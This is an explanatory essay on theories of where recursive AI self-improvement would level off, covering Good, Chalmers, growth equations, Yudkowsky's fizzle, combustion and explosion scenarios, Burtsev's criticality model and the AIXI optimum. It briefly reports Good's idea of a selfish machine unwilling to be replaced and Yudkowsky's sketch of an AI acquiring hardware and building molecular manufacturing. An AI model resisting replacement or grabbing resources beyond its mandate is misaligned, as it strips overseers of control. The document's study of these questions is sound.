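# Predicting where recursive self-improvement in AI would end: the theories and how far they can be trusted

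## What is meant by the end of a self-improvement process?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which use their added capability to help build the next ones. Much of the writing on it is about when the process might start and how fast it would run, which are separate questions from where it would end. The endpoint is the level at which capability stops rising, or a level that it approaches but never passes. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish, so predictions of the endpoint rely on theories from fields as different as economics, logic and physics.

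By late 2026 AI systems do much of the programming in AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models reportedly wrote over 80% of the code it merged as of May. People still choose which research problems matter.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

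Good compares the machines only with people here. He says human intelligence would be left "far behind" but not how far, so his words fit a process that levelled off at a few times human ability as well as one that went on for a thousand generations. He did not claim to know more, and wrote of the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

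Good had already thought about upper limits three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machines might turn out "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating and composing, with most of their work uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He called this possible barrier a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. That was a bet against a ceiling *below* gifted humans. He made no bet about one above them. A note to the same essay defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which is a statement about speed. (He also guessed that all this would come to pass in 1978, so some caution about his odds seems fair.)

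### Chalmers's induction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, which makes it much easier to see what it does and does not establish. He distinguishes three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++, as follows.

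1. Call the first AI+ system AI₁, and call its creator, human or machine, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ.
2. Each AIₙ, unless something interferes, builds an AIₙ₊₁ that is significantly more intelligent than itself.
3. A line of systems that climbs by at least δ every time will eventually reach AI++.

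Chalmers uses "something interferes" to mean that a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention keeps a system from using an ability it has. He calls these defeaters.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 needs a sensible scale, and Chalmers suggests reading δ as a ratio and AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on step 2, which relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, AI₁ can design something significantly more intelligent than anything AI₀ could design, because AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design a system at least δ above itself, and the same reasoning applies to that system.

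With a ratio of 1.1, meaning that each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation is the first to pass 100 times the starting level. Chalmers admits that one might reasonably doubt that the thesis holds forever, but he needs it to hold only within some class of systems, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This weaker claim is sensible if the aim is to show that superintelligence will come, but it leaves the endpoint open, because it doesn't establish whether improvement would continue past the 49th generation.

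### Why steady improvement can still have a limit

It is tempting to shorten the induction to "each generation beats the last, so there is no limit". The shortened version is wrong, and arithmetic is enough to show it. Let the first generation gain 1 unit of capability over the seed system (the system from which the process starts), the second gain 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, each gain half the one before. The running totals are

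1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, …

Suppose the first generation gains 1 unit and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. Every generation improves on the last, but the total never reaches 2, because each gain after the first covers only half of the remaining distance. After ten generations the total is about 1.998. Chalmers's induction avoids this limit only because he fixed a minimum step, δ, and the proportionality thesis guarantees that minimum.

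Chalmers himself gives an example of this kind of failure, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplied together (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …), these gains never raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting point. The process that produced a hundredfold rise also began with a 10% gain, but it gained 10% in every later generation too.

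However, shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 2 at the fourth generation and eventually passes any level, because the gains can be split into endless groups that each add more than 1/2: 1/3 + 1/4, then the next four gains, then the next eight, and so on. The total grows very slowly, first passing 10 at generation 12,367. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the requirement that the gains add up without limit the boundlessness condition, and uses it in a wider analysis of growth equations. Whether there is an endpoint therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink over the whole process, and knowing that they are positive and shrinking is not enough to settle it.

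It is not known which of these patterns real AI systems would follow. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but answers that small differences in design ability can have large effects. In his example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average human would design nothing of importance. This is some evidence that returns are good near the human level, but it is a single comparison between humans and is little guide to the thirtieth generation of machines. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. On the narrow question of the endpoint, the sceptical position is easier to defend, because Chalmers offers the proportionality thesis as plausible, not as a measured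 result.

### Four senses of "endpoint"

People who say that self-improvement "ends" somewhere can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One kind of end is a mathematical limit, a level that the sequence approaches as the number of generations grows. In the example above, the limit is 2. The process never reaches it and never stops, although after ten generations the remaining gap would hardly matter.

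The end can also mean a fixed point, a state that the improvement step leaves unchanged. Suppose that each trip round the loop turns a system of capability *x* into one of capability 1 + *x*/2. Starting from 0, this rule produces the totals 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach 2. A system that started at 2 would produce a successor at 1 + 2/2 = 2, so 2 is both the limit and a fixed point. But a fixed point depends on the improvement step, not on what is possible in general. A system that searches only among small changes to itself may stop at a design that no small change improves, even though far better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because the space of possible minds has very many dimensions and so very many paths through it, and because a designer can also leap to a promising region some distance away. He concedes that there may be regions that neither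 method reaches.

Where self-improvement ends also depends on the test used to judge improvements. Chen and colleagues separate "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria of improvement. They describe the bounded kind as convergent, and it accounts for nearly all the work they survey. A system that has a perfect score on its test cannot improve further by that test, even if there are other things it cannot do.

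In a practical stall, the process stops even though better systems are possible and it could find them. In the halving example, imagine that nobody will pay for a gain smaller than 1/100. Work then ends after the seventh generation, at about 1.98, although the eighth improvement is still available. A shortage of money or energy, a war or a legal ban could all cause a stall, and so could the machines' own preferences. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. Unlike a mathematical limit, a practical stall can end when circumstances change.

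Finally, the end could mean a final design, a particular kind of system that the process settles on, perhaps the same one wherever it starts. A claim about the last system's design is much stronger than a claim about its capability, because two systems could reach the same level by quite different principles, just as two chess players of equal strength can play in different styles. Showing that capability has an upper limit would therefore not show that only one design can reach it.

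### What could set the ceiling

A ceiling is an upper bound on capability under stated conditions, and the process may stop below it. Ord lists six things that could determine how high an intelligence explosion gets:

- Intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game in which the odds are stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict.
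- Resources. With the best possible algorithms and hardware, a civilisation in our solar system still has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
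- Training data. Existing data, and whatever the process can gather as it runs, may contain too little about some skills, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words.
- The seed system. Limitations in the starting AI may bring the ascent to a halt before it meets any of the other five.

Ord does not estimate how high these limits are or say which comes first. No system can exceed the limits of intelligence itself, but the limit for silicon applies only while the process relies on silicon, and a sufficiently able system might invent a replacement. Chalmers wrote that his arguments give some reason to think intelligence might be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible. Ord objects to discussions that tacitly assume the process would reach the limits of intelligence and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He points out that it might level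 off well below those limits, in which case different processes might end at different levels. The disagreement depends on whether a system limited by one paradigm would be able to find the next.

Ord notes two reasons why progress may slow. The system may be nearly perfect, with little room left to improve, or its own size and complexity may hold it back, in which case it can stop long before any optimum. Good considered a version of the second possibility in 1962, though he did not put much faith in it. He wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might face insuperable problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do.

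### Measuring the level

A system's level has to be measured on some scale, and the choice of scale can determine whether that level has an upper limit. Suppose a system's average run between mistakes grows from 100 tasks to 1,000 to 10,000 and on without limit. The share of tasks it gets right then rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, but can never pass 100%. Ord uses these two measures to warn that a quantity can go to infinity without the system becoming unlimited in any interesting sense.

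Many estimates therefore use effective compute, which is easier to count. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, relative to a reference year. If a laboratory has ten times as many chips as in the reference year, and its software needs a fifth of the computation for the same result, its effective compute has risen fiftyfold. Because these increases are often enormous, authors count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from a thousand chips to a billion is a millionfold rise, or 6 OOMs.

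However, effective compute measures input, and more of it may not improve every ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make systems with current architectures and training environments succeed in domains that lack a clean way to rate answers. Chalmers similarly argues that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, would extend to other abilities only to the extent that they rise with it. An endpoint in effective compute is therefore an endpoint in capability only for tasks where more computation keeps helping.

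## Do growth equations say whether improvement stops?

Growth equations, which describe how fast capability rises given its current level, are a common way to model recursive self-improvement. They are good at showing whether improvement would speed up or slow down, but much worse at showing where it would end, because they have an upper limit only if the modeler writes one in or makes an assumption that amounts to one.

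In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. Each doubling would make the systems run twice as fast, so if the first took 2 years, the next would take 1 year, the one after it half a year, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, by which point computing speed would have passed every finite level. Toby Ord retells the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and uses the term "singular growth" for any growth that passes every finite level before some fixed date.

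If each improvement takes half as long as the one before, the times add up like the halving series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which has a finite total. Capability then grows without limit before a final date. The same series describes gains that halve, but in that case capability has a limit and the process can go on forever.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed can become infinite by a finite date even if the machines don't double in speed every generation. If generation n is n² times as fast as the first, the times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum stays below 1.65. If generation n is only n times as fast, the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so speed is finite at every date.

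Solomonoff's model leaves out a lot, including the increasing labour and capital needed to sustain Moore's law, the time it takes to build new factories, and the physical limits on chip speed. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would go to infinity in this way. People use singular models to describe the period before other factors start to dominate, which can cover a huge range of capability even if it is short.

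### The power law

Most recent work starts from one equation,

dA/dt = k·A^p

where A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a positive constant and p sets how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. (Ord writes r for this exponent, a letter that other work on AI research uses for a different quantity.) For any p except 1, the solution is

A^(1 − p) = A₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p)·k·t

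where A₀ is the starting level. For p = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, A₀·e^(kt). With A₀ and k both set to 1, the time needed to reach a given level varies enormously with p:

| p | Capability at time t | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 49.5 | about 5,000 | about 500 billion |
| 0 | 1 + t | 9 | 99 | 999,999 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 | 18 | 1,998 |
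| 1 | e^t | 2.3 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

When p is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that capability goes to infinity at a finite time, A₀^(1 − p) / (k(p − 1)). With A₀ = k = 1, that is time 1 for p = 2 and time 10 for p = 1.1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that any process that always grows at least as fast as the power law goes to infinity no later than this.

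However, no value of p produces an endpoint, because the equation has no level of capability at which growth is zero. When p is below 1, each doubling of capability less than doubles the growth rate, which people often describe as diminishing returns, but capability still passes every level eventually. Growth can still be so slow that improvement would appear to have stopped. In one of Ord's examples, p = −999, and a single doubling takes about 10^298 time units.

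Values of p above 1 have the opposite problem, because something has to interrupt the growth before the date when the equation makes capability infinite. Even if we knew exactly when the interruption would happen, we would learn little about how high capability would get. In the p = 2 row, an interruption at time 0.9 leaves capability at 10, and one at 0.999 leaves it at 1,000.

Real growth sometimes follows such curves for a long time. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population over the past million years was roughly proportional to its size, which is the power law with p = 2. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, for reasons the power law does not include.

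### AI as the research workforce

The usual argument for a particular value of p comes from a law of idea production that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people working at the same time get only twice as much done. The exponent β, which is positive, reflects how new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

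With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones argues that past growth was exponential because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could make that loop much tighter. Ord describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues apply the law to a world in which AI does research as well as people do. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If software needs half as much computation to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce is L = C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's law gives

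dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1 − β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the power law again, with k = δ·C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give p = 1.2, and with A₀ = k = 1, efficiency goes to infinity at time 5. Swapping the two values gives p = 0.8, and efficiency reaches only 32 by time 5. More chips raise k, which speeds up growth, but they don't change p.

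The ratio λ/β leads to the same conclusion. Under Jones's law, when research input grows exponentially at a steady rate, software efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative input. This ratio is called the returns to software R&D, written r, and progress driven by AI researchers accelerates when r is above 1.

In Jones's law, a positive β means that each doubling takes more research effort than the last, by a constant factor, but enough effort always produces another doubling. If there were a best possible algorithm, the effort needed for further improvement would have to rise without limit as software approached it, which can't happen with a constant β. A model of this kind therefore assumes that ideas never run out, whatever the value of r.

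Ord also cautions that, because A measures efficiency, the equation describes more and more copies of researchers who are no cleverer than before, and he suggests calling this a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But this bound applies to growth only while the equation's assumptions hold, so it doesn't help predict the level at which they fail.

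### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI uses cognitive work to improve itself, which lets it do more cognitive work, and he asks how much more. He borrows the idea of a multiplication factor from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons released by the fissions that one neutron causes.

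If each unit of improvement leads to a further half unit, the gains form the halving series again and total 2 units. For any constant factor below 1, the total is 1 divided by (1 − factor), so a factor of 0.9 gives 10 and a factor of 0.99 gives 100. This is the closest a growth equation comes to producing an endpoint by itself. It requires the factor to stay constant and to be known very precisely, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the endpoint tenfold.

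When the factor is above 1, there is no such total. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, the factor was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The growth was slow only because fission products release about 0.6% of the neutrons after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that with the same factor and no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The factor shows that the level will keep climbing and the delay determines how fast, but the climb ended because Fermi decided to stop it.

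He then sketches three possible futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1. The argument for it is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance, so an amount of work w yields a return of only log(w). Reinvesting the return gives log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, and they hardly change after that. All the reinvestment adds only about 1% to the first result. In this future, a million AI systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

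That endpoint depends on how returns are combined, as well as on their being logarithmic. In this sequence, every round starts again from the same w, and its return replaces the previous one. If returns instead accumulate, so that each round adds the logarithm of the sum of w and everything gained so far, the totals run 4.6, 9.3, 13.9, pass 1,000 at around the 160th round, and have no limit. Both versions have logarithmic returns, so choosing between them requires a further claim about how research works.

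Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a more concrete example of self-improvement fizzling out. An optimising compiler translates other programs into faster ones, and it can process its own source code. He supposes that it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds reach a fixed point where it gains nothing. The percentages are illustrative. The compiler stops improving because it has a fixed stock of techniques and has applied them all to itself. Predicting that endpoint would therefore mean looking at the techniques, and the growth rates would be of little use.

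In Yudkowsky's second future, the "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this view AI makes that growth faster but it remains exponential. He attributes something like this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that output could double in anywhere from a month to a year.

The third is the "intelligence explosion", with a factor well above 1. The main evidence is human evolution. If each step in intelligence took exponentially more effort, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, though he thinks a fuller analysis supports it. Even if he is right, evolution provides evidence only about increases in intelligence up to the human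 level.

In Yudkowsky's story about the explosion, the AI first improves its software and acquires more hardware. By the time those improvements run out, it is able enough to design molecular manufacturing, which it uses to build much faster processors. In this scenario the first ceiling is real but temporary, because the AI reaches the next source of improvement before it stalls. To locate the endpoint, one would need to know whether the same thing would happen at each later ceiling, and Yudkowsky offers no curve for that. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem, and proposes that people write down their assumed return curves formally so that they can be tested against history and some of them refuted.

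### Why the time per generation matters

In the power law, every process that outruns all exponentials is also singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log(A)

To solve the equation, let B = log(A). Then dB/dt = (dA/dt)/A = log(A) = B, so B grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from A = 2.72, capability is about 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and about 530 million at time 3. It eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

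If capability grows at the rate f(A) when its level is A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A), and growth is singular if that integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1, which agrees with the table. For f(A) = A·log(A), the integral is infinite, but replacing log(A) with its square makes it finite. Jafari and colleagues use this general test, which mathematicians call the Osgood condition, to rule out singular growth.

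Ord suggests that A·log(A) could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with log(A), because researchers learn a little from each other. He concedes that duplicated work or a growing shortage of ideas would easily break this relationship. On its own, this example gives little reason to expect such growth in practice.

It stops being one when the model allows for time between generations. A differential equation assumes that every improvement starts helping at once, but a new AI system cannot help build the next one until it has been trained. Capability therefore rises in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the feedback grows in jumps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound has to cross the gap.

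Singular growth is impossible if every step takes the same amount of time. If f(A) = A² again, but each generation takes one time unit and adds the square of the current level, the first six levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Capability is 2 at time 1, when the continuous version has gone to infinity. The stepwise growth is still extremely fast, but capability stays finite because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

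Singular growth is possible again if the generation time, meaning the time that one trip round the loop takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many generations fit before a fixed date.
2. The gains have an infinite sum, so that those generations carry capability past every level.

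A model must meet both conditions, however well it meets one of them. Solomonoff's model does, since its doubling times add up to 4 years and the doublings never end.

Two of Ord's examples show how strange the resulting classification can be. In the first, generation n takes 1/n time units and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 time units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process is singular, because the tiny change in the exponent makes its times add up to about 100.6, while the first process's times (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) have no finite sum.

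But anyone comparing levels would call the non-singular process the explosion. Starting from 1, it reaches a number with 620 digits after four generations, shortly after time 2. The singular process, starting from 0, has reached only about 516 at time 100, after roughly 10^224 generations. Whether growth is singular therefore depends on the infinitely distant part of the curve and has almost no bearing on how high a real process gets.

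Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero in practice. Some improvements to AI, such as a successor to the lithography machines behind today's best chips, take decades. Better methods of pretraining take months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that organises its work, in seconds, but a loop that changes only the scaffold would soon run out of gains while the model inside stayed the same. He concludes that growth faster than exponential but not singular is the default. If generation times bottom out while each generation still improves on the last by a fixed proportion, which he finds quite plausible, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

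1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate itself climbs.
3. Generation times reach a minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches an upper limit, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

Suppose each generation is 10% more capable than the last. If the generation time falls from a year to a week, capability goes from growing 10% a year to growing by a factor of about 140 a year. If each generation instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow in a straight line during the third phase. In both cases, the minimum generation time sets the slope of the third phase but does not affect the height of the fourth.

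### Where the plateau comes from

To make the curve flatten, Ord adds a term that slows growth down. The best-known example is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = k·A − k·A²/K

While A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect and growth is exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. K is therefore the ceiling, and whoever uses the equation has to supply it. Early growth reveals little about its value. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, processes with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 both reach about 20 at time 3.

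The same method works for growth of any shape. Subtracting a damping term g(A) from f(A) produces a plateau where g(A) rises to equal f(A), so choosing g amounts to choosing the endpoint. For growth faster than exponential, Ord suggests the damping term f(A)²/K, which stops growth where f(A) equals K. With f(A) = A² and K = 100, the plateau is at A = 10.

The main weakness of growth equations as predictions of an endpoint is that they describe the route to a plateau, but the modeller sets its height. If the multiplication factor is below 1, the equation does yield a height, but then the modeller has set the factor. The same is true of larger models. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's simulation of software progress, for example, takes the distance to the software ceiling as an input.

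In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) assumes that research gets harder as capability approaches a ceiling. He measures capability, x, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Without help from AI, progress is proportional to a power of (1 − x/X), where X is the ceiling, the frontier of the current research paradigm. In his scenarios the power is 2, so research halfway to the frontier is a quarter as productive as at the start.

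Help from AI multiplies this progress. Burtsev divides how much each gain in capability raises later research productivity by how much harder it makes further research. If this ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and he calls the system supercritical. Close to X, the difficulty rises without limit, so the ratio falls towards zero and self-amplification has to end.

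He sets today's capability at 0 and X at 1, then places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 for the sake of illustration. Only the strength of the feedback varies between the scenarios:

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI (0.5) | Years to superintelligence (0.8) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 96.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 1 |
| 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 1 |
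| 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 1 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 1 |

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, broadly in line with expert surveys, and he has no direct measurements of the feedback strength. The table does show that feedback can bring superintelligence forward by 91 years without changing the ceiling.

In the model, self-amplification also ends before improvement does. By Burtsev's formula, a feedback strength of 3 keeps the system supercritical only until capability reaches about 0.3, and a strength of 15 until about 0.87. Capability then continues to rise towards 1 in both cases. An observer who saw the acceleration die away at 0.3 might reasonably think that improvement was nearly over, even though most of the rise in capability was still to come.

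Burtsev says X is not a final ceiling. A new architecture or theoretical insight could raise it, and a self-improving process might go through several bursts, each ending when its paradigm is exhausted. The final level then depends on how many paradigms there are and how far each extends, but the model has no equation for either.

Physical resource limits look like a better source for the missing number, since engineers can measure power and bandwidth. Jafari and colleagues put an upper bound of Φ(I)·φ(t) on the rate of improvement, where I is capability. Electrical power, memory bandwidth and input–output bandwidth each limit useful information processing, and φ(t) is the smallest of these limits. The factor Φ(I) accounts for the possibility that a more capable system learns more from the same amount of processing. They prove that singular growth is impossible if φ(t) is bounded and Φ(I)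 grows at most in proportion to I.

However, this bound limits only the speed of improvement. With constant power, it allows steady growth for ever if Φ(I) = 1, exponential growth for ever if Φ(I) = I, and even singular growth if Φ(I) = I². A cap on a data centre's electricity supply therefore does not imply a plateau without a further argument that a given amount of power can support only a given level of capability.

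The ceiling in Jafari and colleagues' framework comes from their definition of capability. They measure capability by the logarithmic drop in a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks, and they assign each benchmark a minimum possible error. A system that starts with ten times the minimum error on every benchmark can therefore gain at most log(10), or about 2.3 units. Capability on this scale cannot go to infinity under any growth law, provided that no system can beat the assigned minimums. The height of the ceiling depends on those minimums, which Jafari and colleagues take from theory where they can and otherwise set as conservative reference values.

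## What do computability and proof theory say about the upper limit?

Computability theory studies what a program could work out given unlimited time and memory, and proof theory studies what follows from a set of axioms. Both contain limits that no amount of cleverness can remove, which makes them look like better places than growth equations to find a ceiling, but most of those limits are far above what any machine could reach in a reasonable time.

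### The best possible agent

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent, AIXI, that is optimal in a precise mathematical sense. He combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the standard theory of rational choice, as *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and drops those that its experience contradicts. It then compares every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. (Yampolskiy has a theory that all self-improving systems converge on a practical version of AIXI, which is a separate claim.)

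Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure on which AIXI has the highest possible score. They start from an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
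- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

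An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second adds about 0.00078 to its score from the first and 0.00000095 from the second. The measure therefore favours breadth. Legg and Hutter note that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment. A crude program that remembers which action tended to bring reward after each observation would score higher.

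No agent can score more than 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. This ceiling comes partly from the choice of scale, much as a share of correct answers can never exceed 100%.

AIXI cannot run on any computer, because no program can compute K for every environment. No computable agent can equal its score either. Suppose one did. Some environment in E contains a copy of that agent, uses the copy to predict its next action, and gives no reward until the agent does something else. The agent always acts as predicted, so it gets no reward. As the unrewarded steps accumulate, the expected reward from carrying on shrinks towards zero, but the expected reward from changing course does not, because the agent's experience never rules out the environment that would reward a change. Eventually changing course has the higher expected reward, so the agent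 cannot have equalled AIXI's score.

However, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI's choices for the first *m* steps form a finite table, and a program can store any finite table. The reward remaining after step *m* shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so a program with a long enough table falls short of AIXI by less than any chosen amount. The maximum is therefore a mathematical limit, like the 2 that the halving series approaches. This argument proves that the table exists but gives no way to find it. The table would also be enormous: with ten possible perceptions at each step, 20 steps would need more than 10^18 entries.

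The maximum also depends on how one describes environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the top score when it shares the measure's reference machine. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this dependence and to the advantage the measure gives agents that do well in simple environments.

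A bigger problem for predicting an endpoint is that the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it makes the measure's maximum a poor guide to what a given computer could achieve.

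Even an agent with a perfect score would not be omniscient. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to \$10 notes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say "yes" without hesitation, and the questioner then shoots the player, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have survived.

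### How much a closed program can add to itself

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* describes an attempt by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney to define self-improvement for programs. In his definition, a goal is a function that assigns a number to each output, and one program improves on another if, roughly, it does better on the same goal in the same time. An improving sequence is an endless list of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., in which each improves on the one before. If each program also writes the next one, P₁ is recursively self-improving.

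Mahoney then proved a limit on the complexity of these programs. Anyone who has P₁ and the number *n* can reproduce Pₙ by running P₁ to get P₂, running P₂ to get P₃, and continuing until the count reaches *n*. A description of P₁ together with *n* is therefore a description of Pₙ, which gives

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a small correction

Writing down the number one million takes 20 bits, so the millionth program is at most about 20 bits more complex than the first. Even program number 10^100 gains only about 332 bits, or 42 bytes, plus the correction. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

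That conclusion doesn't follow, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a description, not the computation needed to follow it. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its AlphaZero program the rules of chess and no human games. After a few hours of play against itself, it was stronger than a leading chess program. The trained network had millions of adjustable numbers, but in principle its shortest description is hardly longer than the training program, the seed for its random numbers and the length of the run. Almost all of AlphaZero's chess skill came from computation, which Mahoney's bound does not restrict.

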